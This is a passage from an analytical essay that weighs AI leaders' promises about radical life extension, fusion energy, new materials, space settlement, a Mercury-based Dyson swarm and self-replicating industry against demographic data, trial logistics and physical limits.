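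His reply is therefore strongest for aggressive cancers and acute infections and weakest for Alzheimer's, which he also promised to eliminate. To speed up trials for slow diseases, researchers would need surrogate endpoints, which are early biological signs that reliably predict how patients will fare. Amodei and Teslo both want more of them, and Amodei suggests in his June 2026 essay that AI could help develop them. But researchers must first show that a change in the sign predicts a change in health, and the evidence for that comes from trials that are as slow as before.

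Teslo has studied the 12-year campaign to have regulators accept bone density as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials. She says the science was good enough, but the data were scattered among the companies that had run the trials, nobody had much reason to pay for pooling them, and the approval procedure was long and obscure. An AI could have analyzed the pooled data in an afternoon, but only after the companies had agreed to share them.

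## Reversing aging

Trials for osteoporosis, one disease of old age, could measure bone density instead of fractures. But Amodei's promise of a 150-year lifespan concerns aging itself, the general decline that makes osteoporosis, cancer, heart disease and dementia all more likely. People who discuss reversing aging often conflate four goals that differ greatly in difficulty.

Curing a disease removes only one cause of death. Slowing aging makes the body decline less each year, so a treated person of 80 might be as healthy as most people are now at 70. Reversing aging makes an 80-year-old's body work like a younger one, after which it starts to decline again. Longevity escape velocity is the pace of medical progress at which each year's advances add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy, making up for the year they have just lived.

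### Why cures add only a few years

The mortality hazard, the chance that a person dies within a year, rises steeply with age. *Increases in United States life expectancy through reductions in injury-related death* lists it as 0.03 percent for two-year-olds, 7.5 percent for 84-year-olds and 8.4 percent for 85-year-olds. Through most of adult life the hazard doubles about every eight years, a pattern demographers call the Gompertz law.

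Suppose a cure prevents a share *c* of the deaths at every age. The hazard falls to (1 − *c*) of what it was, but it keeps doubling every eight years, so the cure only delays the old level of risk:

delay in years = 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − *c*))

According to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, an American had a 22 percent chance of eventually dying of cancer. With *c* = 0.22, the delay is 2.9 years. An 80-year-old would then face the same risk of dying that a 77-year-old faces today. Most of the people saved by the cure would be old and would die of something else fairly soon.

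Statisticians who work from complete death records get similar results. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* reports that eliminating all cancer deaths in Japan in 1995 would have added 3.84 years to life expectancy at birth for men and 2.76 for women. For heart disease, which killed 31 percent of Americans, the formula gives 4.3 years and the American tables give almost 4. Curing one disease slightly increases the gain from curing another. In 1965, eliminating cancer in Japan would have added only about two years, probably because more of the people saved would soon have died of a stroke.

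The table uses the same simple model to compare the four goals. It assumes a life expectancy of 80 at birth and shows the extra years each change would bring.

| Change | Newborn | Person aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies of cancer | 3 | 2 |
| Nobody dies of cancer or heart disease | 9 | 7 |
| Aging runs at half speed from now on | 64 | 11 |
| One treatment at 60 reverses 20 years of aging | – | 18 |
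| Escape velocity | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

Medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age about 430-fold to raise life expectancy to 150 through cures alone. The same would be true if general AI developed the cures. Curing cancer would spare millions of people a great deal of suffering, but it would add about three years to the average life. Slowing aging would do far more for a newborn, but less for a 60-year-old, who has already done most of their aging. Amodei hopes that most people alive today might live as long as they wish, which would require reversing aging in those who are already old.

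### Whether the twentieth century points to 150

Amodei bases the figure of 150 on a comparison with the twentieth century, when life expectancy nearly doubled. He acknowledges that this was mostly because fewer people died young. In a hypothetical population where 40 percent of people die at the age of one and the rest at 66, life expectancy is 40. Preventing all the infant deaths raises it to 66, even though no adult lives longer. Rich countries have little left to gain this way. By the American figures above, preventing every death before the age of three would now add only about half a year.

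Amodei defends the comparison in a footnote. He is willing to ignore the biological differences and look at the overall trend, because any smooth trend in something complex combines many unlike parts. This argument is reasonable while a trend continues. Computer chips, for example, improved steadily for decades through a series of unrelated inventions. But growth in US life expectancy has slowed from about 0.3 percent a year half a century ago to about 0.05 percent a year recently, according to *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*.

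The slowdown matters for the version of the argument that Amodei gave at Davos, which assumes that a century of biology would double the human lifespan, PYMNTS reported. At 0.05 percent a year, a century of progress would add about four years. *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the geneticist David Sinclair, one of the field's optimists, estimates that science now adds about three months a year, which would still add only 25 years over a century. Even if AI perfectly compressed a century of progress at either rate, lifespans would not get near 150, so the forecast depends on a new kind of discovery, one that acts on aging itself.

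Amodei argues that such a discovery is possible because drugs already raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent with few ill effects, and some turtles live 200 years, so humans are clearly not at a theoretical limit. He does not name the drugs. The best-known candidate, rapamycin, has lengthened the lives of mice by roughly 10 to 25 percent in repeated experiments. Biologists have achieved larger gains in simpler animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* mentions that silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan.

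These results show that the speed of aging can change, but the gains may be smaller in animals that already live long. Turtles are even weaker evidence. They show that a vertebrate can live 200 years, but their bodies evolved to do so over millions of years, and doctors would have to achieve something similar in adult humans. The oldest person on record died at 122, so with a life expectancy of 150, the average person would live 28 years longer than she did.

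### Olshansky's objection

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow because of aging. He told TIME (2024) that he had expected the slowdown to begin early in the twenty-first century. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, he and his colleagues tested this prediction with death records from 1990 to 2019 for some of the world's longest-lived populations.

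Researchers reported in *Nature Aging* that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 and that deaths had become more concentrated in a narrow range of old ages. Farrelly (2024), in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, quotes their conclusion that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15 percent for women and 5 percent for men. The researchers judged radical life extension implausible in this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed".

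Most critics concentrate on that condition. William Mair, who studies aging at Harvard, agrees that average life expectancy rose over those years while the maximum lifespan did not. But in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), he sees a need for "moonshots", ambitious projects that may well fail. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) argues that the maximum has stayed flat because doctors have treated diseases one at a time and have not yet used any treatment that slows aging. It adds that in animals such treatments delay many diseases together and also raise the maximum lifespan. The advocacy site Fight Aging! similarly says that the biotech industry has only begun to work on the causes of aging, though it concedes that none of these therapies has reached patients widely.

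Olshansky could accept nearly all of this. Scientific American reported that he calls continued radical life extension an "untested hypothesis" and wants more research on aging, mainly to give people more healthy years. His data undermine Amodei's argument from the trend, but they cannot rule out an untried drug, and they don't show who would find one. General AI might well find it sooner than people would if the missing discovery is an idea, but more ideas will help much less if researchers mainly lack a way to tell whether their treatments work.

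### How to tell whether a treatment works

Suppose researchers give healthy 60-year-olds a drug that halves the speed of aging, which would be a great success. On the first day, the treated group has the same risk of death as the placebo group. After five years, the treated group has aged two and a half years less, and its death rate is about 20 percent lower. In the simple model above, a trial of 10,000 people would need eight or nine years to show the difference reliably. If the drug slowed aging by only a tenth, even a trial of 40,000 people would be too small to show the effect within a decade.

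Reversing aging would be much easier to detect than slowing it. A treatment that took 20 years off a person's age would immediately cut their death rate by more than four-fifths, and a trial of 2,000 people in their sixties could show this in little more than a year. Amodei's reply that very effective drugs need only short trials therefore applies better to reversal, though researchers would still have to wait to see whether delayed harms such as cancer appeared.

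For anything weaker, researchers need a biomarker, a measurement they can use in place of death as an outcome. The most developed candidates are epigenetic clocks, statistical models that estimate a person's age or risk of death from the pattern of small chemical tags on their DNA, called methylation. Building a clock is a narrow task, and scientists had built several before general AI models were of much use to them.

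A trustworthy biomarker of aging has to predict death and also change when a treatment slows aging, by an amount that matches the years of life gained. This should hold for different kinds of treatment, and a treatment must not be able to improve the marker without improving health. Gray hair predicts death quite well because old people have more of it, but dyeing it does not prolong life. Amodei wants to avoid this problem when he asks for markers that are not "Goodhart-able", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

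Existing clocks don't yet meet this standard. In CALERIE, a trial in which volunteers ate less for two years, one clock showed slightly slower aging and two others showed no clear change. Nobody knows yet which clocks were right, because the volunteers will live for decades. Companies also have to test their treatments on particular illnesses, Griffin points out, because the FDA does not recognize aging as a disease.

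General AI could search stored blood samples for better markers of aging, including samples from people whose later health researchers already know, but specialized statistical models can do that too. With either approach, researchers want markers to help them find a treatment that slows human aging, but they need such a treatment to check that the markers respond to it correctly, and they have none. They could test markers in mice, which live only two or three years, but a marker that works in mice may fail in people. An AI that understood aging well enough to predict the result might shorten this process considerably, though researchers would still need data on some human deaths to confirm its prediction.

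### Cellular reprogramming

The most ambitious attempt at reversal targets the epigenome, the chemical marks that help determine which genes a cell uses. A nerve cell and a skin cell have nearly the same DNA but different marks. Sinclair thinks aging is largely a loss of the information in these marks and that cells could recover it.

In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC, can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. In a living body that would be disastrous, because a nerve cell that becomes a stem cell no longer carries signals and may start a tumor. Partial reprogramming aims to stop earlier, when the cell works like a young one but keeps its original function. Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard switched on three of the genes and left out MYC, which, as Refractor explains, is strongly linked to cancer. In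 2020 the laboratory reported that this made damaged optic nerves regrow and restored sight in mice.

Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, is testing the method in people with a treatment called ER-100. Doctors inject a harmless virus into the eye to carry the three genes into the cells of the optic nerve. The genes work only while the patient takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off. American regulators cleared the trial in January 2026, and doctors treated the first patient in June.

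On October 8, Life Biosciences (2026) reported results for three people with glaucoma 56 days after their injections. None had serious side effects, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two did better on a standard test of how well they could see points of light across their field of vision. For both, at least 28 percent of the points improved by more than 4 decibels, the test's unit.

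*Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) described these as early signs of improved vision. They are too weak to show that the treatment works, because the trial has no placebo group and people often improve on this test with practice. Even a clear success would not show whether the cells had become younger or had only healed, which Pete Williams, an eye researcher in Melbourne, calls "a bigger question" in *World-first* (Ledford, 2026).

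The eye is also a safer place to start than some other organs. Matt Kaeberlein, who runs a healthy-aging business, told Ledford that life-threatening side effects are less likely there, but that reprogramming has a high potential for catastrophic side effects. The risk grows with the number of cells treated. The body has several trillion cells with a nucleus, so if reprogramming turned one in a billion cancerous, treating them all would create several thousand cancer cells. The company says it is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation and is taking age-related diseases one at a time.

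Sinclair's laboratory is trying to treat the whole body with SL-100, an oral drug mixture. In October he reported that it extended the average lifespan of mice bred to age very fast by 25 percent. Griffin writes that a journalist at the presentation noted that median lifespan rose by only 15.4 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance in an unfinished study. Sinclair's team has not published the data or named the ingredients. Another Harvard group tested a different chemical mixture in live mice and found that it either did nothing or was toxic, depending on the dose.

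Twenty years passed between Yamanaka's discovery and the first patient. A better scientist might have thought of partial reprogramming sooner, and Amodei expects powerful AI to discover ways to control this kind of cell change more finely. But after 2020 the idea already existed, and Life Biosciences spent much of the time before the trial checking for harm in rodents and monkeys. General AI could choose better doses and design safer switches, but it would still have to wait to see whether the animals developed tumors.

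### The OpenAI and Retro model

Retro Biosciences, a start-up that hopes to lengthen life, wanted better versions of Yamanaka's proteins because the natural ones convert fewer than 0.1 percent of cells and can take three weeks or more. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how the two companies redesigned two of them, SOX2 and KLF4, with a specialized AI model called GPT-4b micro.

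OpenAI started from a small version of GPT-4o, one of its general language models, and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, but also on descriptions of the proteins, related sequences from other species and lists of proteins that work together. Researchers could then ask for a protein with particular properties. This helped because SOX2 and KLF4 are mostly floppy and have no single stable shape, so tools that rely on shapes are less useful for them. There are about 10^1000 possible versions of the two proteins, but conventional methods change only a few of their amino acids at a time.

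Retro's scientists tested the model's suggestions in human skin and connective-tissue cells. More than 30 percent of the new SOX2 designs beat the natural protein, despite differing from it by over 100 of its 317 amino acids on average. Conventional searches usually succeed less than 10 percent of the time. For KLF4, nearly half the designs improved on the best mixtures from the first round, while human experts had earlier found one improvement in 19 attempts. The best combinations raised stem-cell markers more than 50-fold. Cells with the new proteins also showed less DNA damage after exposure to a toxic drug, but the statistical evidence for this was much weaker.

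OpenAI writes that the finding held up across several donors, cell types and ways of delivering the proteins, but the companies ran those tests themselves. OpenAI published the work partly so that others could repeat it, but has not made the model broadly available. OpenAI discloses at the end of its account that Sam Altman is an investor in Retro.

The 50-fold figure measures how strongly cells show signs of becoming stem cells, not how much they are rejuvenated. Partial reprogramming must stop before cells reach that state. Retro's mixture also keeps MYC, the gene that Sinclair's laboratory removed because of the risk of cancer. More efficient conversion is useful for growing replacement cells in a dish, but in a patient it could make the process harder to stop in time. Retro would have to show in animals, and then in people, that the new proteins are safe.

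GPT-4b micro is a narrow tool, judged by what the finished system can do, and OpenAI presents it as a success for a "domain-specific model". OpenAI built it from a general language model, but one far short of general AI. The scientists chose the proteins, built the screening method and decided what counted as success. A general system might take over those choices and save time between experiments. But it has no obvious advantage in writing the protein sequences, and no AI can skip the weeks the cells need to change.

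### What escape velocity would take

Sinclair estimates that life expectancy rises by three months each year, so medicine would have to improve four times as fast to reach escape velocity, the point at which life expectancy rises by a year each year. People who do not age would still die from accidents and infections, so Bostrom estimates that they would live about 1,400 years on average.

In *Escape Velocity*, the biologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) argued that a modest first success in extending life could lead to much larger gains. He was commenting on a radio debate in which Sinclair had suggested that medicine could lengthen life only modestly, perhaps by 30 percent. Leon Kass, a bioethicist who opposed life extension, replied that modest successes in science often lead to advances far beyond what anyone expected. De Grey agreed with Kass on this point, though he wanted the longer lives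 that Kass feared.

De Grey's argument works only if each treatment keeps people alive until the next one is ready. In the simple model, halving the speed of aging gives a 60-year-old about 11 more years, slightly less than the 12 years that Narasimhan says an average drug takes to develop. Reversing 20 years of aging gives them 18, which leaves some time to spare even at today's pace. General AI could widen that margin by shortening the search for the next treatment. But that treatment would have to repair the damage the first one left behind, which would be harder. For example, reprogramming resets the marks on a cell's DNA but does not correct the mutations collected over a lifetime.

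## Energy and space

Engineers can test a reactor or a spacecraft without waiting for patients to age, but they have to build it first, usually at great expense. A lack of knowledge, machinery, money or permission can hold such a project back, and smarter AI helps most directly with the lack of knowledge. The work behind the promises about energy and space ranges from existing software to proposals for dismantling a planet.

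### Controlling a fusion plasma

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. A tokamak, the most common type of fusion machine, heats hydrogen in a ring-shaped chamber to about 100 million °C. The gas becomes a plasma, a cloud of charged particles, and magnetic coils around the chamber hold it away from the walls. The plasma can drift or stretch within milliseconds, so a computer has to adjust the coils constantly.

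Engineers usually calculate the coil currents in advance, then design separate controllers to correct the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to redo much of this work for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues, including Hassabis, replaced these controllers with a single neural network. The team turned its goals for the plasma into a score and trained the network by trial and error on a simulated tokamak until it scored well. They then ran it on a real tokamak, TCV in Switzerland, without further adjustment.

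The network set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. In a test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.75 centimeters in the plasma's outline and 0.5 percent in its current. In another test the network held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for a fifth of a second.

The learned method mainly saves engineers time. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have held the two plasmas as well, but only after a lot of work. Georgescu (2022), in *Machine learning helps control tokamak plasmas*, notes that traditional controllers can produce the shapes in the study, but that the learned method is more straightforward.

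Other programs predict plasma instabilities. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly escapes its magnetic confinement, which can damage a large machine. By 2019, researchers had trained neural networks to predict disruptions. In 2024, a Princeton-led team used a neural network on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to forecast a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead. The team's controller then changed the plasma's heating and shape in time to avoid the instability.

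*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations of learned magnetic control on five tokamaks in Switzerland, the United States and China. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, a 2025 paper, describes a controller for one of these machines that works without the usual calculation of the plasma's shape during the experiment. Adishchev and colleagues trained their own controller to start up a plasma, which means raising its current while moving it off the chamber wall. In 1,024 simulated attempts on the Chinese tokamak EAST, the controller got the plasma into the right type of shape in 86 percent of attempts and kept it there until the end of the 1.2-second run in 58 percent. At the highest currents, only 28 percent of attempts lasted to the end, though some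 of those targets may be physically impossible.

*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV with a different kind of network, but leaves routine use to future work. Four years after the first result, learned control still looks more like an experimental technique than a standard one. All of these controllers are narrow AI. They need fast responses and a good simulator, and knowledge of the world outside the tokamak would not improve them.

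### From a controlled plasma to a power station

Physicists rate a fusion machine by its gain, *Q*, which is the fusion energy it produces divided by the energy that heats the fuel. Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine has yet achieved a *Q* above 1. That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, fires lasers at a pellet of fuel. In December 2022 it produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The highest *Q* from a tokamak is about 0.67, which the JET machine in England reached in 1997.

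Shankland's employer, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), hopes its SPARC tokamak near Boston will be next. CFS has a partnership with Google DeepMind, whose TORAX software simulates the plasma so engineers can look for efficient ways to run the machine. Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership* points out that DeepMind's work covers modeling and operation and does not change SPARC's core design.

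According to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), CFS planned to turn SPARC fully on in late 2026 or early 2027. Fortune (2026) reported that CFS had installed the first of 18 large magnets by January 2026. In July its chief executive said SPARC was about 80 percent complete and gave no new finishing date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The remaining work was mostly assembly, which better control software does not speed up.

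SPARC will not generate electricity, but CFS plans to build a power station in Virginia, ARC, that will. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) expects ARC to turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of electricity for the grid from the early 2030s. The company says the design rests on solid physics, but that data from SPARC will reduce some of the uncertainty. Those data would be useful even to an AI that understood plasma very well.

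Fusion reactors also need walls that can withstand neutrons. Most designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and neutrons carry off 80 percent of the energy released. Magnetic fields do not stop these neutrons, so they hit the wall, knock its atoms out of place and make it brittle. No laboratory has a neutron source that can reproduce years of this damage at full strength, though Spain is building one.

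Tritium is also scarce. Half of any stock decays in about 12 years, and almost none occurs naturally. Running nonstop, ARC would burn about 60 kilograms a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons strike it. No fusion machine has yet made all the tritium it burns.

Even a reactor that works can be too expensive. CFS has raised $4 billion and has yet to finish its demonstration machine. Two fission reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion and started seven years late, although engineers had understood the physics for decades. Licensing may be easier for fusion than it was for fission, because in 2023 American regulators decided to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors.

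General AI could help with much of this. It could compare thousands of designs for the lithium system, or catch mistakes before they reach the building site. But the neutron tests and the concrete work would still take time. If ARC starts in 2032 and the world's fusion capacity then doubles every two years, fusion would match today's worldwide electricity consumption in about 2058, two decades after the period in which Altman expects abundant energy.

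Other sources could provide that abundance sooner. Electricity from large solar farms became about 90 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2023, without general AI. In the United States, solar projects now often wait for permission to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of proposed power plants and batteries waiting to connect at the end of 2024, more than the capacity of all the country's existing power stations, though developers abandon most such proposals. Narrow AI can help, for instance by calculating from the weather how much current a power line can safely carry at any moment, but new lines still need the consent of landowners and local governments.

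### New materials

Better materials would improve reactor walls, batteries and solar cells. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a program that searches for new crystals. It swaps elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates the energy of each result. A crystal counts as stable if rearranging its atoms into other compounds would not lower their energy. The team checked the best candidates with slower quantum calculations and used the answers to retrain the network. It reported 2.2 million new structures and rated 381,000 of them as stable, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known before.

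Other laboratories had already made 736 of GNoME's structures independently. This suggests that its estimates of stability are sound, but GNoME did not contribute to those discoveries. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes them impractical for batteries.

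Researchers in Berkeley, California, built a robot laboratory, the A-Lab, to make predicted compounds. Its robots mixed and heated powders and examined the products with X-rays, while software generated a new recipe after each failure. In 2023 the team claimed 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds, with atoms mixed at random over positions where the prediction had put them in strict order.

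A similar dispute followed in 2025, when Microsoft reported that its MatterGen program had designed a crystal to have a chosen stiffness. A laboratory made the crystal and measured a stiffness within 20 percent of the target. A chemist then pointed out that the crystal appeared to match a disordered compound from the early 1970s. The best-known figure for AI's effect on the whole field comes from a 2024 preprint, which claimed that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more materials. In 2025 MIT, the author's university, announced that it had no confidence in the data.

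Narrow tools can propose crystals far faster than laboratories can make and identify them. GNoME's estimates also don't cover whether a crystal would survive a reactor's neutrons or cost too much to manufacture. More furnaces and careful X-ray work would help with the backlog. A general AI that checked its own results as skeptically as Palgrave and Schoop did could have caught the A-Lab team's mistakes, but a crystallographer could have caught them too.

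### AI's own demand for electricity

Bob Mumgaard, the head of CFS, told Axios that everyone talks about how much energy AI will use, but that AI can also help with supply. The demand has come before the help with supply. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centers had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total, and would use about 945 by 2030. AI accounts for most of the expected growth but only part of current use.

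ARC, the fusion plant planned by Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), would produce about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year. Meeting the growth in data centers' electricity use by 2030 would take about 150 plants of that size, and on CFS's schedule none will be running by then. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from ARC, half its output. For the rest of this decade, AI will therefore make clean electricity scarcer for everybody else unless companies build other power stations fast enough.

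General models account for most of this electricity use. A plasma controller is a tiny neural network, and even AlphaFold took far less computing to train than GPT-4. The narrow tools for fusion and materials research would, on their own, add very little to a country's electricity use.

### Rockets, probes and settlements

Better rockets and probes don't require general AI. The price of carrying a kilogram into orbit fell from roughly $55,000 on the Space Shuttle to under $3,000 on SpaceX's Falcon 9, largely through cheaper manufacturing and rockets that land for reuse. NASA's Perseverance rover has steered itself for most of its journey across Mars using narrow navigation software. General models can take over some of the planning, which people had done since the first rovers. In December 2025, NASA engineers had Claude plan two of Perseverance's drives.

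Distance limits what a better probe can achieve. Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, took 49 years to travel as far as light does in a day. At that speed it would need more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Reaching the stars within a lifetime would take far more energy per kilogram of spacecraft, and even a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need over 40 years to reach the nearest one. Hassabis's journey to the stars could begin around 2030 only as design work on the ship.

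Reasoning alone can't supply some of the knowledge that permanent settlements need. Mars has 38 percent of Earth's gravity, and no one knows whether children could grow up healthy there. Life support is also hard to keep in balance. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a huge greenhouse in Arizona. Over sixteen months, oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent, and the managers had to pump more in. A good opportunity to fly to Mars comes only every 26 months, so a decade allows four or five rounds of trial and error.

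A base supplied from Earth mostly needs money. A settlement that could survive without those supplies would have to make its own medicines, pumps and computer chips, which Elon Musk has estimated would take about a million people. Machines that could do most of those people's work would make a small settlement far more plausible, and this is the first real argument for general AI in this area.

### Taking Mercury apart

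Capturing much of the Sun's output would be a far larger project, and nobody needs it for ordinary purposes, because the sunlight reaching Earth already carries thousands of times the energy humanity uses. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued that an advanced civilization could easily send probes to other galaxies, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens. They proposed powering the launches with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built with material from the planet Mercury.

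Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square meter. That is enough for an iron sheet half a millimeter thick. Armstrong and Sandberg then make five assumptions:

- The project starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
- Collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power.
- A tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram.
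- Half of the material is suitable for collectors.
- It takes five years to process the material and put the finished collectors in orbit.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun averages about 9,000 watts per square meter, so the first panels supply 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that power lifts 33 kilograms of rock a second, or 5.3 million tons in five years. Half of the rock is suitable for collectors and makes about 670 square kilometers of them. These power far more mining, which yields more collectors, and so on. Growth comes in five-year steps at first and then smooths out. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years.

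The finished swarm is 42 million billion times the size of the first array, so reaching that size takes about 55 doublings. To fit them into 31 years, plus five for the last batch to reach orbit, the collecting area has to double about every eight months. Energy hardly slows this down, because on the same assumptions a collector supplies the energy used to make it in less than three days.

The schedule therefore depends on mines, furnaces and launchers, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume multiply as fast as the power supply, because "any task that can be performed, can be automated". They cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-copying lunar factory in support, and argue that a government could already set up a small mine on Mercury if it were willing to pay. But they expect self-copying machines and AI only at some point in the next few millennia. Their paper shows that the project may be physically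 possible, but does not support a date in the 2030s.

Engineers disagree about how close self-replicating probes are. Ellery (2022) is optimistic in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, while Marinko (2026) is skeptical in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*. A cautious 1980 design, which Armstrong and Sandberg use as an upper limit on size, would have weighed 500 tons and taken 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would have gathered fuel slowly.

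Mercury is also a difficult place to start a factory. Project Dyson's *Mercury self replicating factory pathway* lists surface temperatures of up to 700 kelvins (about 430 °C) and a solar day of 176 Earth days. The first panels would spend about half of that time in darkness.

Heat becomes a much worse problem later. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman likes the paper as exploratory engineering but criticizes this part of it. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If most of that work happens in four years, and nine-tenths of the power used becomes heat instead of doing that work, the machines have to get rid of about 10^23 watts. To radiate that much heat, Mercury's present surface would have to be at about 13,000 °C, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. Even if only 1 percent of the total power became heat on the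 planet, the surface would reach about 4,000 °C, far above iron's melting point of 1,538 °C.

Builders could launch raw rock into space and process it there, using enormous radiators to shed the heat, or they could work much more slowly. Greater intelligence might find a better plan, but it can't change how fast a hot surface loses heat.

The builders would also need permission. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming a planet, and a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block the sunlight that keeps people on Earth alive. The builders could leave a gap, but billions of people would have to trust them to keep it open.

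### How fast machines could build more machines

Kording and Marinescu's ceiling on the value of intelligence rests on the assumption that physical output will stay scarce. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how that scarcity might end and divide the industrial expansion into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through cameras and giving advice as they work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work would double output, better management would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again. Together these would raise output twelvefold, which they round to tenfold. Robots that build robots come next, followed eventually by machines on the scale of molecules.

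They estimate the speed of the robot stage in two ways. The first starts with American factories, which produce about half the value of their own equipment and buildings each year, so they could copy themselves in about two years if all their output went into new factories. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories, and of building them in a hurry, lengthens this to one or two years, and cheap AI labor shortens it to about one. Elsewhere in the note they say "a few years", which better reflects how uncertain these figures are. By comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

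Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. From past cost declines across the economy, they infer that the growth rate would double after every three doublings. If the first doubling took a year, thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, would then take just under six years. They would take almost ten years if the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, and thirty years if it stayed constant. Davidson and Hadshar admit that one type of equipment that stayed expensive could slow everything else.

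Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, has better data for the first doublings, from government tables of what 402 American industries bought from each other in 2017. An economy now consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots could do the work and owners reinvested everything, Binder calculates, output would double about once a year, or in under two years with construction delays. If owners reinvested half, doubling would take 20 months. Growth would be slower at the start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and two more to double again.

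These figures for how fast an automated economy could copy itself depend on a machine that does not exist. Binder writes that current AI is not close to doing all human work. A post about a Forethought podcast with him says that his analyses make such an expansion look possible but "say very little about its likelihood". *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind his article, notes that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best. One reader of the series suggested that factories for advanced chips might be too slow to double every year. Binder thinks regulation would only delay the expansion, because permissive countries would grow rich and others would follow, but many rich cities have restricted profitable building for decades.

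His method can also test the Mercury schedule. If the machinery has to double as often as the collectors, the time for 55 doublings depends heavily on how fast factories can copy themselves.

| Time for machinery to double | Basis | 55 doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 months | *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with production redesigned for robots | 18 to 37 years |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar; Binder | 55 years |
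| About 2 years | Binder, for an economy without fossil fuels | 110 years |
| 6 years | Most recent doubling of the world's robots | 330 years |

All of these figures come from factories on Earth, with air, water, roads and suppliers nearby. Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year timeline requires machinery on Mercury to copy itself at about the rate in the most optimistic row of the table.

Abundant energy on Earth requires much less automation. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining ones. Twenty times today's electricity would be abundant by almost any reasonable definition. A mixture of specialized robots and human workers might achieve it, though more slowly.

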